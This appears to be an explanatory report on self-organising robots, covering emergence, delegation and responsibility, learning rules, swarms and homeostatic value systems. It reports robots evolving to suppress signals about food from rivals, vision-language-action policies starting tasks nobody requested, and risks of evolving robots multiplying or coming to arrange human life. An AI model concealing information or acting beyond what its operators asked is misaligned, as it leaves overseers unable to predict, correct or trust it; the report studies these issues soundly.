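# How far designers can trust and delegate responsibility to self-organising autonomous robots

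## What self-organising robots are and what delegating to them means

A self-organising robot is one whose behaviour emerges from interaction between its parts, its body and its surroundings, without a central plan made in advance. It may be a single machine, such as a walking robot whose gait depends on the build of its legs and the slope of the ground, or a swarm, which is a group of robots that coordinate through local rules without a central controller. Interest in such robots comes from the difficulty of programming machines for places like the seabed or a collapsed building. Engineers can specify every movement of a factory machine, but not of a machine in these places, because nobody knows beforehand what it will meet there. A robot that forms its own behaviour might cope better, but the people who send it are less able to predict what it will do. How much they can reasonably delegate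 to it depends on the kind of machine and on exactly what they hand over.

### Three machines

A robot arm in a factory picks up an object and places it on a conveyor belt. Straube, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) use this example in *The Challenge of Autonomy* to distinguish automation from autonomy. Engineers have tested and optimised the arm's motions, and the arm repeats them precisely without making any decisions. Automation in this sense means carrying out a sequence that people fixed beforehand. If the object lies a hand's breadth from its usual place, a purely automated arm makes the same motion and misses it.

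Early robot lawn mowers, as Straube and colleagues describe them, did no planning. They drove until they reached a signal wire, turned by a random angle and drove on until they reached the wire again. This cut the grass, but very inefficiently. Mowers now on sale build a map, plan a path and follow it. The owner sets the goal and the mower works out the route, which is a modest form of autonomy. The International Organization for Standardization's draft *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from the robot's current state and sensing, without human intervention. People decide what those intended tasks are. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and the draft requires some degree of it before a machine counts as a robot, so a remotely operated manipulator is classed only as a "robotic device".

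The philosopher Klaus Mainzer (2005), in *The Embodied Mind*, describes a different kind of machine, a small wheeled robot that learns to avoid obstacles without being given a rule for doing so. It has sensors for nearby objects and for collisions, and a simple neural network, a set of connected units whose connections change in strength with use. When the robot bumps into something, the units for "object near" and "collision" are active together, which strengthens the link between them. Eventually, detecting a nearby object is enough to make the robot turn aside. Mainzer also cites a robot at the University of Illinois that walks down a shallow slope with a natural, human-like gait. It has no central controller and is driven by gravity, inertia and the impact of its feet. This robot does not learn, and its gait comes from the fit between its body and the slope.

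### Emergent behaviour and embodied cognition

The wheeled robot and the slope walker both show self-organisation, meaning order that arises from interactions among a system's parts and surroundings without a central plan. The avoiding and the walking are emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole system that is not written into any part and is hard to foresee from the parts. Self-organisation is a process that often produces emergent behaviour, but not always. Müller-Schloer and Sick (2008), in *Controlled Emergence and Self-Organization*, point out that a few components with a predefined way of interacting can organise themselves without producing anything emergent.

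A system is emergent in a weak sense when it has a type of property that none of its parts has. A flock of simulated birds that avoids obstacles is an example, because no single bird has the flock's property. A car's weight is not emergent, because each part also has a weight and the car's weight is their sum. Philosophers also speak of strong emergence, where nobody could explain the behaviour of the whole from the parts even in principle. Müller-Schloer and Sick hold that no artificial system is emergent in this strong sense, because all of them obey the laws of nature. Some systems are still hard to predict because they are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to learn what they will do is to run or simulate them step by step.

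In robotics, *Organic Computing and Complex Dynamical Systems* (Mainzer, 2008) reserves the term "emergent" for behaviour that nobody preprogrammed and that results from the interaction of robot and environment. The path of a robot hand does not count if a planner has calculated it in advance. By this test the mower's route is not emergent either, even though no human chose it and the owner could not have predicted it. An engineer can check the mower's map and plan to find out why it turned left, but has only a set of connection strengths and a history of collisions to explain what the wheeled robot does.

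Embodied cognition is the view that thinking happens partly through the body and its interactions with the world. Mainzer argues that most human knowledge does not consist of explicit statements in a formal language, although classical artificial intelligence assumed that all knowledge must. An infant, for example, learns to categorise things by touching, grasping and tasting them. A robot's behaviour also depends on its body. When a six-legged robot lifts one leg, the load on the other five changes at once through the robot's weight, the stiffness of its body and the ground, although no cable or line of code connects the legs for that purpose. Reading the program is therefore not enough to know what the robot will do, and Mainzer warns that such unplanned connections can produce sudden instability as well as useful adaptation. Mainzer also suggests that artificial minds could one day have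 intentions and emotions of their own, which goes well beyond machines that walk, avoid obstacles and sort objects.

### The design problem of the 2000s

Engineers usually work from the top down. They write a specification, divide the system into subsystems, build each one and check that the result meets the specification. *Designed Versus Intrinsic Computation* attributes the success of this method to "divide and conquer", which lets engineers ignore the inner workings of each subsystem while they think about the whole.

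This procedure does not work for emergent behaviour, which appears only when the components work together. Branke and Schmeck (2008) conclude in *Evolutionary Design of Emergent Behavior* that a designer cannot know how a choice about one component will affect the whole system without running the system, in reality or in simulation. The designer therefore has to work by repeated trials, often guided by an engineer's intuition. Emergent behaviour can be welcome or unwelcome, and Branke and Schmeck give the brain as an example of the first and the traffic jam as an example of the second.

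These authors belonged to organic computing, a research movement that grew up in Germany after 2001 and sought computer systems able to configure, repair and protect themselves. In *Organic Computing*, Müller-Schloer, von der Malsburg and Würtz (2004) promised systems that would behave more like intelligent assistants than rigid order-takers, and that would cost less to design because nobody would have to program every variant in advance. They also warned of potentially serious drawbacks. In January 2006 the movement met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, with Mainzer among the participants. The summary of the meeting, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Organic Computing* (2006), describes a conflict between letting emergent processes run freely, which generates new and unexpected results, and the engineers' need to guarantee the behaviour they want and avoid side effects.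 The participants could not agree on a concise definition of emergence, although they moved towards ways of measuring it.

Mainzer (2006), in *The emergence of self-conscious systems from symbolic AI to embodied robotics*, argued that in technology, as in natural evolution, self-organisation does not automatically lead to desired results. Mainzer called the resulting task "controlled emergence", which means that designers let behaviour form by itself, but within bounds that people have set and with some means of steering it. Müller-Schloer and Sick, who use the same phrase, admit that it looks like a contradiction. They propose to resolve it by controlling the range of outcomes while leaving individual movements free. In their observer/controller architecture, one layer watches the self-organising system and intervenes when it leaves acceptable states.

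There was some reason to think this could work, as Mainzer notes that researchers had already controlled chaos in chemical, fluid and biological systems. Mainzer compares this kind of control to an acrobat on a tightrope, who stays up by making small corrections at the right moment. But the simpler versions work only when the system is already close to the desired state and somebody knows which few quantities to watch. A robot on unfamiliar ground may meet neither condition. In 2008, Mainzer left open the question of how far designers can go in simulating complex systems while avoiding uncontrolled risks.

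Bellman, Landauer and Nelson, in *Systems Engineering for Organic Computing*, observe that "emergence" usually means a surprise, often an unpleasant one, and they treat design and control as something that engineers and the system share. Looking back after fifteen years, Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, describe the change as a transfer of decisions from design time to runtime, and from the engineer to the system. They want the system to have partial autonomy and insist that the user keep ultimate control. They also claim a narrower benefit than the early promises. In their view, organic systems return to acceptable performance sooner after a disturbance than conventional ones, but are not faster or better in general. The case for delegating to such a system therefore depends on how often disturbances occur and how serious they are. In a factory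 hall where disturbances are rare, delegation may not justify the loss of predictability.

### Trust, reliance and delegation

In this report, trust means willingness to rely on a robot, and reliance means the act of depending on it. A rescue team with no other way into a collapsed building may rely on a robot that it does not trust. Trust is justified when evidence supports the reliance. People can come to trust a robot a good deal because it has never failed in easy conditions, but that record is weak evidence of how it will perform in hard ones.

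Delegating a decision to a robot means letting the robot make it, within stated limits, instead of making or approving it oneself. Delegation is narrower than reliance. An operator who steers a robot arm by remote control relies on its motors to hold a load but delegates nothing, because the operator makes every decision.

People can accept robots without trusting them. In a population survey that Straube and colleagues discuss, fewer than 10% of respondents doubted that society needs robots, yet only one in three or four considered robots and AI reliable and free of error. Respondents put space, the deep sea and rescue among the areas where robots should be used first, and were much more wary of robots in human care. Straube and colleagues suspect that distance partly explains this difference, since few people have any personal connection with the seabed. The survey measured attitudes, so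 it cannot establish whether robots deserve trust.

### What can pass to the robot

Suppose an energy company sends an underwater robot to inspect four kilometres of pipeline. The company sets the goal and delegates the choice of actions to the robot, including its path, its speed, and whether to circle back for a second look at a joint that came out blurred. The robot takes a short cut close to the pipe, a current catches it, and it breaks a valve. Nobody at the company chose the short cut, but the company is still responsible for the damage, because it chose the goal and the robot can neither explain itself to the valve's owner nor pay for the repair.

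Most accounts of robot autonomy assume this arrangement. Straube and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that reaches goals specified by humans without human intervention along the way. *Autonomous robotics for space exploration*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes robots that carry out complex tasks independently while people make the strategic decisions and intervene when necessary.

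The line between choosing actions and choosing goals is not perfectly sharp. A robot that breaks off an inspection to recharge has, in a way, set itself a goal. But as long as recharging serves the inspection, it is a step towards the company's goal and counts as a choice of action. The robot would be choosing goals only if it could give up the inspection for something that ranked higher on its own internal measures, such as sparing its battery or avoiding damage, and the company had agreed to let it.

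"Responsibility" has several meanings that are easy to confuse, and in a single case each can apply to a different party. An engineer who says that the robot is responsible for the inspection means only that the job falls to the robot, and a machine can be given a task of that kind without difficulty. People are morally answerable when others can fairly ask them for reasons and blame them if the reasons are bad. In the pipeline case, this might be the manager who launched the robot despite a warning about currents, or the engineer who skipped a test. Legal liability means having to pay or bear a penalty under the law. It can fall on a company that did nothing blameworthy, as often happens when a product is defective.

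Self-organisation strains moral answerability most. If a planner produced the short cut, an investigator can look for a faulty map or a badly chosen safety margin, and for the person behind it. But there may be no such fault if the short cut developed over months of interaction between the robot and the sea. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no person seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. Mainzer responded in 2006 by calling for a new moral responsibility in dealing with robots, and *From embodied mind to embodied robotics* (Mainzer, 2009) adds that self-organisation needs self-control of the technical system. A technical control layer can reduce the number of broken valves, but it does not settle who is morally answerable for those that still break.

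### Self-organisation in robots now in service

Most robots in service today have only limited self-organisation. Factory arms repeat programmed motions, and household machines follow maps and plans. Straube and colleagues reported in 2023 that most robot missions, in both hostile environments and everyday settings, were teleoperated by a person at a safe distance. In 2017, Tomforde and colleagues still described organic computing as a long-term research project.

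Through machine learning, a neural network can acquire strategies that no expert wrote down, and a robot that runs one may act in ways its makers find hard to explain. But the makers usually finish training the network before the robot starts work, so the robot does not keep changing while it works. Robots whose behaviour forms by itself are found mainly in laboratories. Max Planck Society's *Robots start learning* describes the work of the researchers Der and Ay, who use self-organisation and embodied intelligence instead of a control program that prescribes what the robot should do. The trainer's role is then to observe what a robot does best and foster it.

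## How behaviour arises that no designer specified

In *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, Der and Martius (2015) gave simulated robots a very small neural network and started them with no task, reward or stored movements. The robots still began to crawl, walk and turn wheels. The whole mechanism fits into two short equations.

### One body and one learning rule

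Each joint of these robots has a sensor that measures its angle and a motor that moves it towards a commanded angle. A single layer of artificial neurons turns the sensor readings into motor commands:

yᵢ = tanh( Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ xⱼ + hᵢ )

Here xⱼ is the reading of sensor j, yᵢ is the command to motor i, and Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. The threshold hᵢ shifts the command up or down, and the function tanh keeps it between −1 and +1. The network has no map or plan. It would be a set of reflexes if its connections were fixed, but they keep changing while the robot moves.

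The best-known rule for changing connections is the one in Mainzer's wheeled robot, which comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb and links units that are active together. Der and Martius found that on their robots this rule typically leads to a fixed posture. A variant that uses rates of change can produce movement, but it stops learning as soon as the motor commands stop changing. Their own rule, differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), brings in the effect of the outside world:

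τ · dCᵢⱼ/dt = (dỹᵢ/dt) · (dxⱼ/dt) − Cᵢⱼ

- The left side is the speed at which the connection changes. The constant τ sets the time scale, and with it how long the robot tends to stay in one pattern of movement.
- dxⱼ/dt is the speed at which the sensor reading is changing.
- dỹᵢ/dt is a reconstructed change in the motor command. An "inverse model" takes the sensor changes that follow a command and works back to the command that would explain them. *Reach Space Analysis of Baseline Differential Extrinsic Plasticity Control* describes the result as the command change that would have produced the movement without any interference from the environment. It differs from the real one whenever the floor or an obstacle has affected the movement.
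- −Cᵢⱼ makes the connection fade unless new movement renews it.

Der and Martius sum up the rule as "chaining together what changes together". The inverse model is only a table of numbers, M, that relates sensor changes to motor changes. Another step rescales the connections to keep their overall strength at a chosen level, κ. If κ is too low, the robot comes to rest, and if it is too high, the movement becomes chaotic. In between, the robot's movement is coordinated but does not settle permanently.

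At the start of each experiment every connection is zero and every joint is in its middle position. Neither this starting state nor the learning rule favours bending a knee forwards over bending it backwards. In this sense the robot is symmetrical, and it can begin to move only if something breaks the symmetry.

Contact with the ground started the simulated humanoid's 18 motors moving. Der and Martius released the robot upright, slightly above the floor, and it dropped onto its feet, tipped onto its arms and lay face down. The impact and the robot's weight bent the joints a little, so the sensors gave their first non-zero readings and the connections began to change. Small movements grew, the hips began to sway from side to side, and after a long series of other patterns the robot crawled forwards. It went forwards because the lower legs trail behind when it is on its hands and knees, which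 makes crawling backwards harder. When Der and Martius weakened the arms, the robot developed a lower crawl.

Random trial and error would have had little chance of finding this. Der and Martius consider a robot that sends each motor one of only five possible commands, 50 times a second. For 18 motors, the number of different one-second movements has more than 600 digits. The body and the floor rule out nearly all of them, because only certain ones produce sensor changes that keep them going.

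A six-legged robot, or hexapod, was a harder case because its body is almost the same front to back. In most experiments it swayed or jumped on the spot. Der and Martius then set some entries of M by hand and gave the network an additional, slightly delayed copy of some leg-sensor readings. In one version, four negative entries favoured neighbouring legs on the same side swinging forward and back in opposite directions. Within seconds the robot walked with its legs touching down in pairs, hind, middle and front. It later changed to a trot and, after its front legs got stuck, to the tripod gait common in insects, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing. With a different set of entries, the robot went directly to the tripod gait, and then to two other gaits when the experimenters shortened the sensor delay. The hand-set entries therefore influenced which gaits were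 likely, while the stuck legs and the sensor delay influenced which of them appeared and when.

Behaviour that looks purposeful is poor evidence that a robot has goals. When Der and Martius fixed the humanoid's hands to the cranks of a heavy wheel, it came to turn the wheel steadily. Two robots on opposite cranks synchronised their movements through the forces that each sensed from the other. The network contained no representation of a wheel, a partner or a goal, although an onlooker would say that the robots were cooperating on a task. A robot with drives and set points, the subject of the next section, does have internal quantities that an engineer can identify.

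Der and Martius also copied the hexapod's connection strengths at moments during its different gaits and ran it on the frozen copies, which reproduced all the gaits. The humanoid's crawling modes also returned in most cases, though some needed a push. This suggests a compromise where engineers let a behaviour form in the laboratory and then deploy a controller that no longer changes. The frozen controller still reacts to its sensors, but it cannot develop a new gait after getting stuck, and that ability is much of the reason for using self-organisation.

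All these experiments were done in simulation. Der and Martius consider the gap to real machines a minor problem, because the patterns survive changes in the physical details. That is a reason to expect a real robot to produce some coordinated movement, but not the same movement each time. *DEP-RL* (2022), which uses the rule to generate exploratory movements for robots that learn from rewards, notes that in simple systems very small disturbances affect which behaviour DEP settles into. The rule itself contains no random element. *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013), which uses a related rule, likewise reports that a fully deterministic robot can vary its behaviour without an observer being able to identify the exact source of the variation.

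### A group and two shelters

Interaction between robots can have the same effect as interaction between a body and the floor. Suppose ten small robots wander about an arena with two identical shelters, A and B. A robot that reaches a shelter may stop there, and is more likely to stop if other robots are already resting there. Every two seconds, a resting robot checks whether to leave, and it is less likely to leave if others are resting in the same shelter. This is positive feedback, because robots become more likely to join a group and stay in it as the group grows.

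*On self-organised aggregation dynamics in swarms of robots with informed robots* (Firat, Ferrante and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas for such a rule. With n other robots resting nearby, the chance of stopping is 0.03 + 0.48(1 − e^(−2.6n)) and the chance of leaving at each check is e^(−2.2n). The feedback is strong even for small n, since a single resting neighbour raises the chance of stopping from 3% to about 47% and lowers the chance of leaving from 100% to about 11%.

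| Other robots resting nearby | Chance of stopping | Chance of leaving at each check | Average stay if the number does not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 100% | 2 seconds |
| 1 | 47% | 11% | 18 seconds |
| 2 | 51% | 1.2% | just under 3 minutes |
| 3 | 51% | 0.14% | about 25 minutes |

Say that after a few minutes three robots happen to be resting in A and one in B. The robot in B leaves at its next check. Each robot in A has two neighbours and will stay for nearly three minutes on average. A newcomer has a 51% chance of stopping in A but only a 3% chance of stopping in B, and if one stops in A, the average stay there rises to about 25 minutes. Most of the robots are now very likely to gather in A. But A's early lead came from chance encounters. Since the shelters are identical and every robot follows the same rule, B was just as likely to take the lead, and over the long term most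 of the robots must gather in each shelter in half of all runs. The designer can predict that most of the robots will end up together, but not which shelter they will occupy in any one run.

Garnier, Jost and colleagues, in *Collective Decision-Making by a Group of Cockroach-like Robots*, ran this experiment with ten real robots, each about two centimetres long, using a rule that biologists had measured in cockroaches. At the end of 20 one-hour runs, an average of 75.5% of the robots were under the winning shelter, which varied from run to run. If each robot had picked a shelter by tossing a coin, eight or more would have shared one in only about one run in nine.

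When one shelter was too small for the whole group, the robots mostly gathered under the other. When both were big enough but one was larger, they usually gathered under the larger one, though in some runs they ended up under the smaller. No robot could measure a shelter, so the comparison happened only at the level of the group.

Firat and colleagues looked for a way to steer where a swarm gathers. They simulated swarms of 20 to 100 robots with two sites, one black and one white, and programmed some "informed" robots never to stop at the white site. The other robots could not identify them. With fewer than 20% of the robots informed, the swarm regularly gathered at the black site. As with the hexapod's hand-set connections, a small intervention changed how the whole system was likely to behave. The result also implies that a few robots with a faulty sensor that made them ignore one site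 could redirect the swarm in the same way.

### Strategies that evolved

In evolutionary robotics, the designer specifies only how controllers are scored. A computer generates controllers at random, tests them, keeps the ones that score best, and mixes and mutates them to make the next generation.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, used this method on simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. The population was 100 groups of ten robots, and the best-scoring 20% became the parents of the next generation.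 Mitri and colleagues ran 500 generations and repeated the process 20 times.

At first the robots flashed their blue lights at random. As they got better at finding food and staying there, more blue light came from around the food, and other robots evolved to approach it. This caused crowding, because only eight robots could feed at once. Robots that kept their lights off near the food then scored better. After about 50 generations, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. By the end, 61.5% of them never lit up near the food.

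National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* called this deception, whereas Mitri and colleagues call it information suppression. Their term is better because nothing in the experiment suggests that any robot intended to mislead another. Selection removed controllers that gave away the food. The score did not take light into account, so nobody had specified concealment, but Mitri and colleagues had reasoned beforehand that competition should favour it. They were surprised that it never became complete. They explain that as the light became less informative, fewer robots followed it, so a robot lost less by shining and the pressure to conceal weakened before the shining had disappeared.

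The final robots also differed considerably. About a third avoided blue light, and another third were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average. A buyer who tested one robot would learn little about the others.

So far, most of this evolution has happened inside computers. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) consider what would change if physical robots reproduced and evolved, for instance in mines, in nuclear plants or on other planets. They call this second-order engineering, because people would build the process that builds the robots. They see three main dangers. The robots might multiply until they used up space or materials. The robots might evolve harmful ways of doing their task, such as cutting up car tires for the rubber. Or they might become so much more capable than people that they ended up arranging human life.

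Some of these dangers are nearer than others. In 2021 no 3D printer could make a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors, and as long as that holds, robots cannot multiply without a factory that people run. To keep it that way, Eiben and colleagues propose that all reproduction take place in a central facility that can limit numbers, test each new robot and shut the process down. They also consider building in values, but point out that evolution may alter these, so people would have to recheck them in every new robot. Harmful ways of doing a task are the most immediate concern, because they can arise without runaway reproduction or great intelligence if the score leaves something out, as it did in the food experiment.

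### Unexpected behaviour in learned controllers

Learned controllers have developed useful behaviour that nobody specified. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) describes a real robot with soft arms that learned in part from a fixed sequence of movements for hugging and lifting a box. When the researchers knocked the box out of its arms and pushed it elsewhere, the robot opened its arms, approached the box and lifted it again. The fixed sequence could not do that, and the reward did not specify it. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports similar recoveries by a controller that learned household tasks from demonstrations. None of the demonstrations showed how to recover from a mistake, yet the controller often did, sometimes by using its other arm. It recovered more readily than the previous year's version, which had trained on 50 tasks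 instead of 100.

Robots that act on written instructions can also develop unwelcome behaviour that nobody designed. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) examines vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If the instruction is missing, garbled or impossible to carry out, the robot may pick a task that the scene allows and complete it, when a person would expect it to stay still. The cause is the training data, which pairs every input with a demonstrated action and contains no examples of waiting. The usual tests miss this fault because they count how often a robot completes the task it was given, not how often it starts one that nobody requested.

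When a robot receives a blank instruction, nobody has delegated to it the choice of actions or the choice of goals. It tidies the table because its training left it with a default, not because it wants to, and in practice that default takes the place of a person's goal. Recovering a dropped box and starting an unrequested task both come from networks that produce behaviour beyond their examples, so engineers cannot simply keep the first ability and remove the second.

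### Not knowing the rules, the result or the surroundings

People describe all these robots as unpredictable, but they can be so for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

Sometimes engineers do not know the rules that a robot follows. They can print out every connection strength in a household robot's network and still be unable to say what the robot will do when given a blank instruction, because nobody wrote down a rule that a person could read. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calls such controllers black boxes and notes that it is hard to tell even whether a robot's training covered its current situation well. Studying the network further can help, as can using a controller with a simpler structure.

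The rules for DEP and the shelters are short, but their results are hard to work out. The obvious remedy is to run repeated simulations. Firat and colleagues ran 200 for each condition and obtained good estimates of the odds. Using equations to save this effort can give wrong answers. When they used parameters from earlier cockroach research, the equations predicted that about 80% of the robots had to be informed, but the simulated swarm needed fewer than 20%. Other parameter values narrowed the gap.

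Designers can understand a robot's rules and easily compute the result, yet still not know enough about its surroundings. The pipeline robot in the previous section would have hit the valve even with a perfectly readable planner, because nobody knew about the current. *Deployment-Time Reliability* argues that real environments vary and change so much that any robot in service will eventually meet a situation it handles badly, however much data went into its training. Surveys, better sensors, wider margins and trials at sea help with an unknown current, but a faster computer does not.

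Designers may still be able to predict something about what a controller will do without knowing its details. Mitri and colleagues could hardly have predicted concealment from a list of 33 artificial genes, but they foresaw the direction of change because they knew what the score rewarded.

### Computational irreducibility and what it leaves open

Results are hardest to work out for computationally irreducible systems, where the only way to find them is to run the system step by step. The orbit of a single planet around the sun is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position a century from now without computing each day in between.

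Mainzer explains irreducibility with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either black or white. The colour of each cell in a new row depends on the colours of three neighbouring cells in the row above. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule sets the new cell's colour for each of them, so there are 256 possible rules. Some produce predictable stripes. Others produce patterns so irregular that the only apparent way to obtain the thousandth row is to work out the 999 before it. Mainzer concludes that even people who know all of a system's local rules may be unable to compute its future, and so have to "wait and observe the actual development". He applies this to atoms, cells and the brain, though he allows that short-term trends can be forecast, as with the weather.

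This is a sound warning against assuming that simple rules have simple results, but it needs two qualifications for robots. First, an irreducible system is still computable in the ordinary sense, since anyone can run the rule. If a simulation runs faster than the real robot, engineers can use it to forecast what the robot will do. Such forecasts fail mainly because the simulated floor differs from the real one and the robot's behaviour magnifies the difference. Mainzer's own example of several planets disturbing one another is similar. That system is chaotic, so small errors about its starting state grow until the forecast is useless.

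The second qualification is more important for safety. A person who cannot predict a trajectory may still be able to prove a bound on it. In Mainzer's automata, a cell can affect only itself and its two neighbours in the next step. A change to one cell can therefore spread by at most one cell on each side per step, so after 1,000 steps its effects lie within a strip of 2,001 cells. This holds for all 256 rules, including those whose patterns nobody can foresee.

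The same reasoning applies to robots. Nobody can predict which gait a DEP robot will adopt next, but the tanh function keeps every motor command between −1 and +1, and the rescaling keeps the overall strength of the connections below κ. Both limits hold whatever path the robot takes and whatever floor it is on. The shelter robots of Garnier and colleagues have a top speed of four centimetres a second, so after a minute each is at most 2.4 metres from where it started, whatever route it took.

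A provable bound may not cover what matters. A limit on motor commands, for example, does not stop a humanoid from falling on somebody. The speed limit assumes that nothing else moves the robot, but a current can carry an underwater robot much faster than its propellers could. Not every bound can be proved, either. Some cellular automata can imitate any computer, and Alan Turing's work implies that no general method can decide, for every starting pattern, whether such an automaton will ever reach a given state. Engineers can reduce this problem by choosing designs for which the important limits are easy to prove. The section on proof and testing covers how far this works for whole swarms.

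Eiben and colleagues similarly argue that we can't predict exactly how robots will evolve in the real world, but that forecasts can still be useful, as weather and epidemic models are without being right in every detail. An operator deciding whether to release a swarm in a harbour may need only the odds of a few outcomes and a firm limit on the worst of them.

### Emergence and the observer

If behaviour counts as emergent partly because it is hard to foresee, then whether it is emergent may depend on who is observing it. Vega and Nowzari (2025) argue in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* that it always does. Earlier work had already tied emergence to how much detail an observer can see and how much of the system is in view. Vega and Nowzari add what the observer knows about the system's inner workings.

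Vega and Nowzari give the example of six evenly spaced dots moving around a circle. Four different mechanisms could produce this motion, and a person who sees only the dots cannot tell which one did. The dots may be parts of one rigid object, like the animals on a merry-go-round, in which case nothing emerges. They may be separate objects that a common outside force carries round, which Vega and Nowzari call nominal emergence. They may be robots that have one crude sensor and turn one way when they see another robot ahead and the other way when they do not. Or they may be robots whose controllers contain instructions for forming a circle around a target. Vega and Nowzari class both kinds of robot as weakly emergent, since each robot responds to the others, but accept only the robots with the crude sensor as a swarm.

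Vega and Nowzari take up an objection from the complexity researcher Carlos Gershenson that emergence would then measure only human ignorance and would disappear once somebody understood the system. They reply that a classification should always state the knowledge it assumes. This is a sensible rule for reporting results, but their claim that emergence is ultimately subjective goes too far. Whether the six robots respond to one another is a fact about the robots, and their own formal definitions rely on it. Observers differ in how surprising they find the circle and how confidently they can name the mechanism. The usual definition of emergent behaviour combines a property of the machine ("not written into any part") with the limits of somebody's knowledge of it ("hard to foresee").

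The mechanism matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the robots, because systems can look identical through hours of calm conditions and then behave very differently after a disturbance. Suppose somebody holds one of the six dots still. If the dots form a rigid object, all six stop. If an outside force is carrying them, the other five continue as before. If they are robots that respond to one another, the rest of the circle changes in a way that depends on their rules.

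## How a robot can have a value system of its own

Nothing that happens to a DEP robot is better or worse for it. For example, the simulated humanoid that came to turn a heavy wheel had no internal variable that would have worsened if it had lain on the floor instead. A value system is a part of a controller that rates outcomes as better or worse. It is embodied if the ratings depend on internal variables tied to the robot's body, such as energy or damage.

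If the pipeline robot has such a system and its battery runs low, the system ranks reaching the docking station above inspecting another hundred metres of pipe. It also directs attention, so the robot gives more weight to the dock's beacon than to a blurred joint. If the robot learns, docking in time strengthens whatever led to it, and the robot may turn back earlier on the next trip. In *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, Page (2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that anything that must keep itself going in a changing world needs these functions, because "selection without valuation cannot guide decisions or actions". Most robots in service manage without such a value system because people recharge and repair them.

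Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, distinguishes internal variables that directly influence what a machine does from passive telemetry, which only reports the machine's state. Only the first kind can belong to a value system, so a battery gauge alone does not give a robot one.

### From the homeostat to the value map

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an early machine of this kind, the homeostat, in the late 1940s and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the currents in the others. Ashby set an acceptable range for each magnet. If a magnet left its range, a stepping switch kept changing that unit's electrical settings until the magnet stayed within range. Each switch had 25 positions in no meaningful order, so the machine could try 390,625 combinations. Ashby used the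 term "essential variables" for quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive, such as body temperature.

The homeostat distinguished only between acceptable and unacceptable states. It also kept no record of which settings had worked, so if conditions changed and then changed back, it had to search again.

The American neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and colleagues combined value with learning in a series of robots named Darwin, whose controllers they modelled on the brain. Darwin VII, from around 2000, picked up blocks with a gripper that measured how well they conducted electricity. The designers treated conductivity as taste and decided in advance which taste was good. When the robot "tasted" a block, a value signal changed the active connections in its controller. The robot learned to link the patterns on the blocks with their taste, and eventually it avoided bad-tasting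 blocks on sight.

The cognitive scientists Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier described a similar robot, which Mainzer uses as an example. It has a camera, a gripper and wheels, and its job is to collect certain objects and bring them to a home base. The objects have strongly or slightly textured surfaces, and the robot must tell conductive ones from non-conductive ones. Its sensor networks feed an attention map and a feature map, which form a loop with the motors, so what the robot attends to affects how it moves and therefore what it senses next. Another network, the value map, modulates this loop.

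Mainzer writes that the values represent the robot's "intentions and motivations", but also that the value map works according to the robot's task. People gave the robot that task. The value map is the robot's own only in the sense that it is inside the controller, since no object in the arena benefits or harms the robot. A value system is more plausibly the robot's own if it depends on the state of the robot's body.

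### Reward as a fall in drive

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward, and a designer decides how much reward each outcome brings. Homeostatic reinforcement learning calculates the reward from the state of the body instead. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed it as a theory of animal behaviour. It has four parts:

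- The internal state H is a list of bodily variables, h₁ to h_N, such as energy and temperature.
- The set point H* is the preferred value of each variable.
- The drive D(H) measures how far the internal state is from the set point. The general formula is D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m), where the exponents n and m determine how strongly large deviations count. With n = 2 and m = 1 the drive is the squared distance.
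- The reward is the fall in drive. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, then r = D(H) − D(H + K).

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) defines the reward as the fall in drive multiplied by a constant, which does not change the principle.

For example, a robot could have one variable, energy, with a set point of 1. Its drive is the squared distance between its energy and the set point, and each charging session adds 0.2 to its energy.

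| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

A meal is worth a lot to a depleted robot but nothing to one at 0.9, because it carries that robot as far above the set point as it was below. At 1.0 the meal counts as a punishment. If every meal earned a fixed reward, its value would not vary in this way, and the robot would have reason to keep charging indefinitely. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) cites earlier work which found that a simple reward for capturing food does not lead to homeostatic behaviour. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of defining a bodily reward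 and found that the difference in drive worked best.

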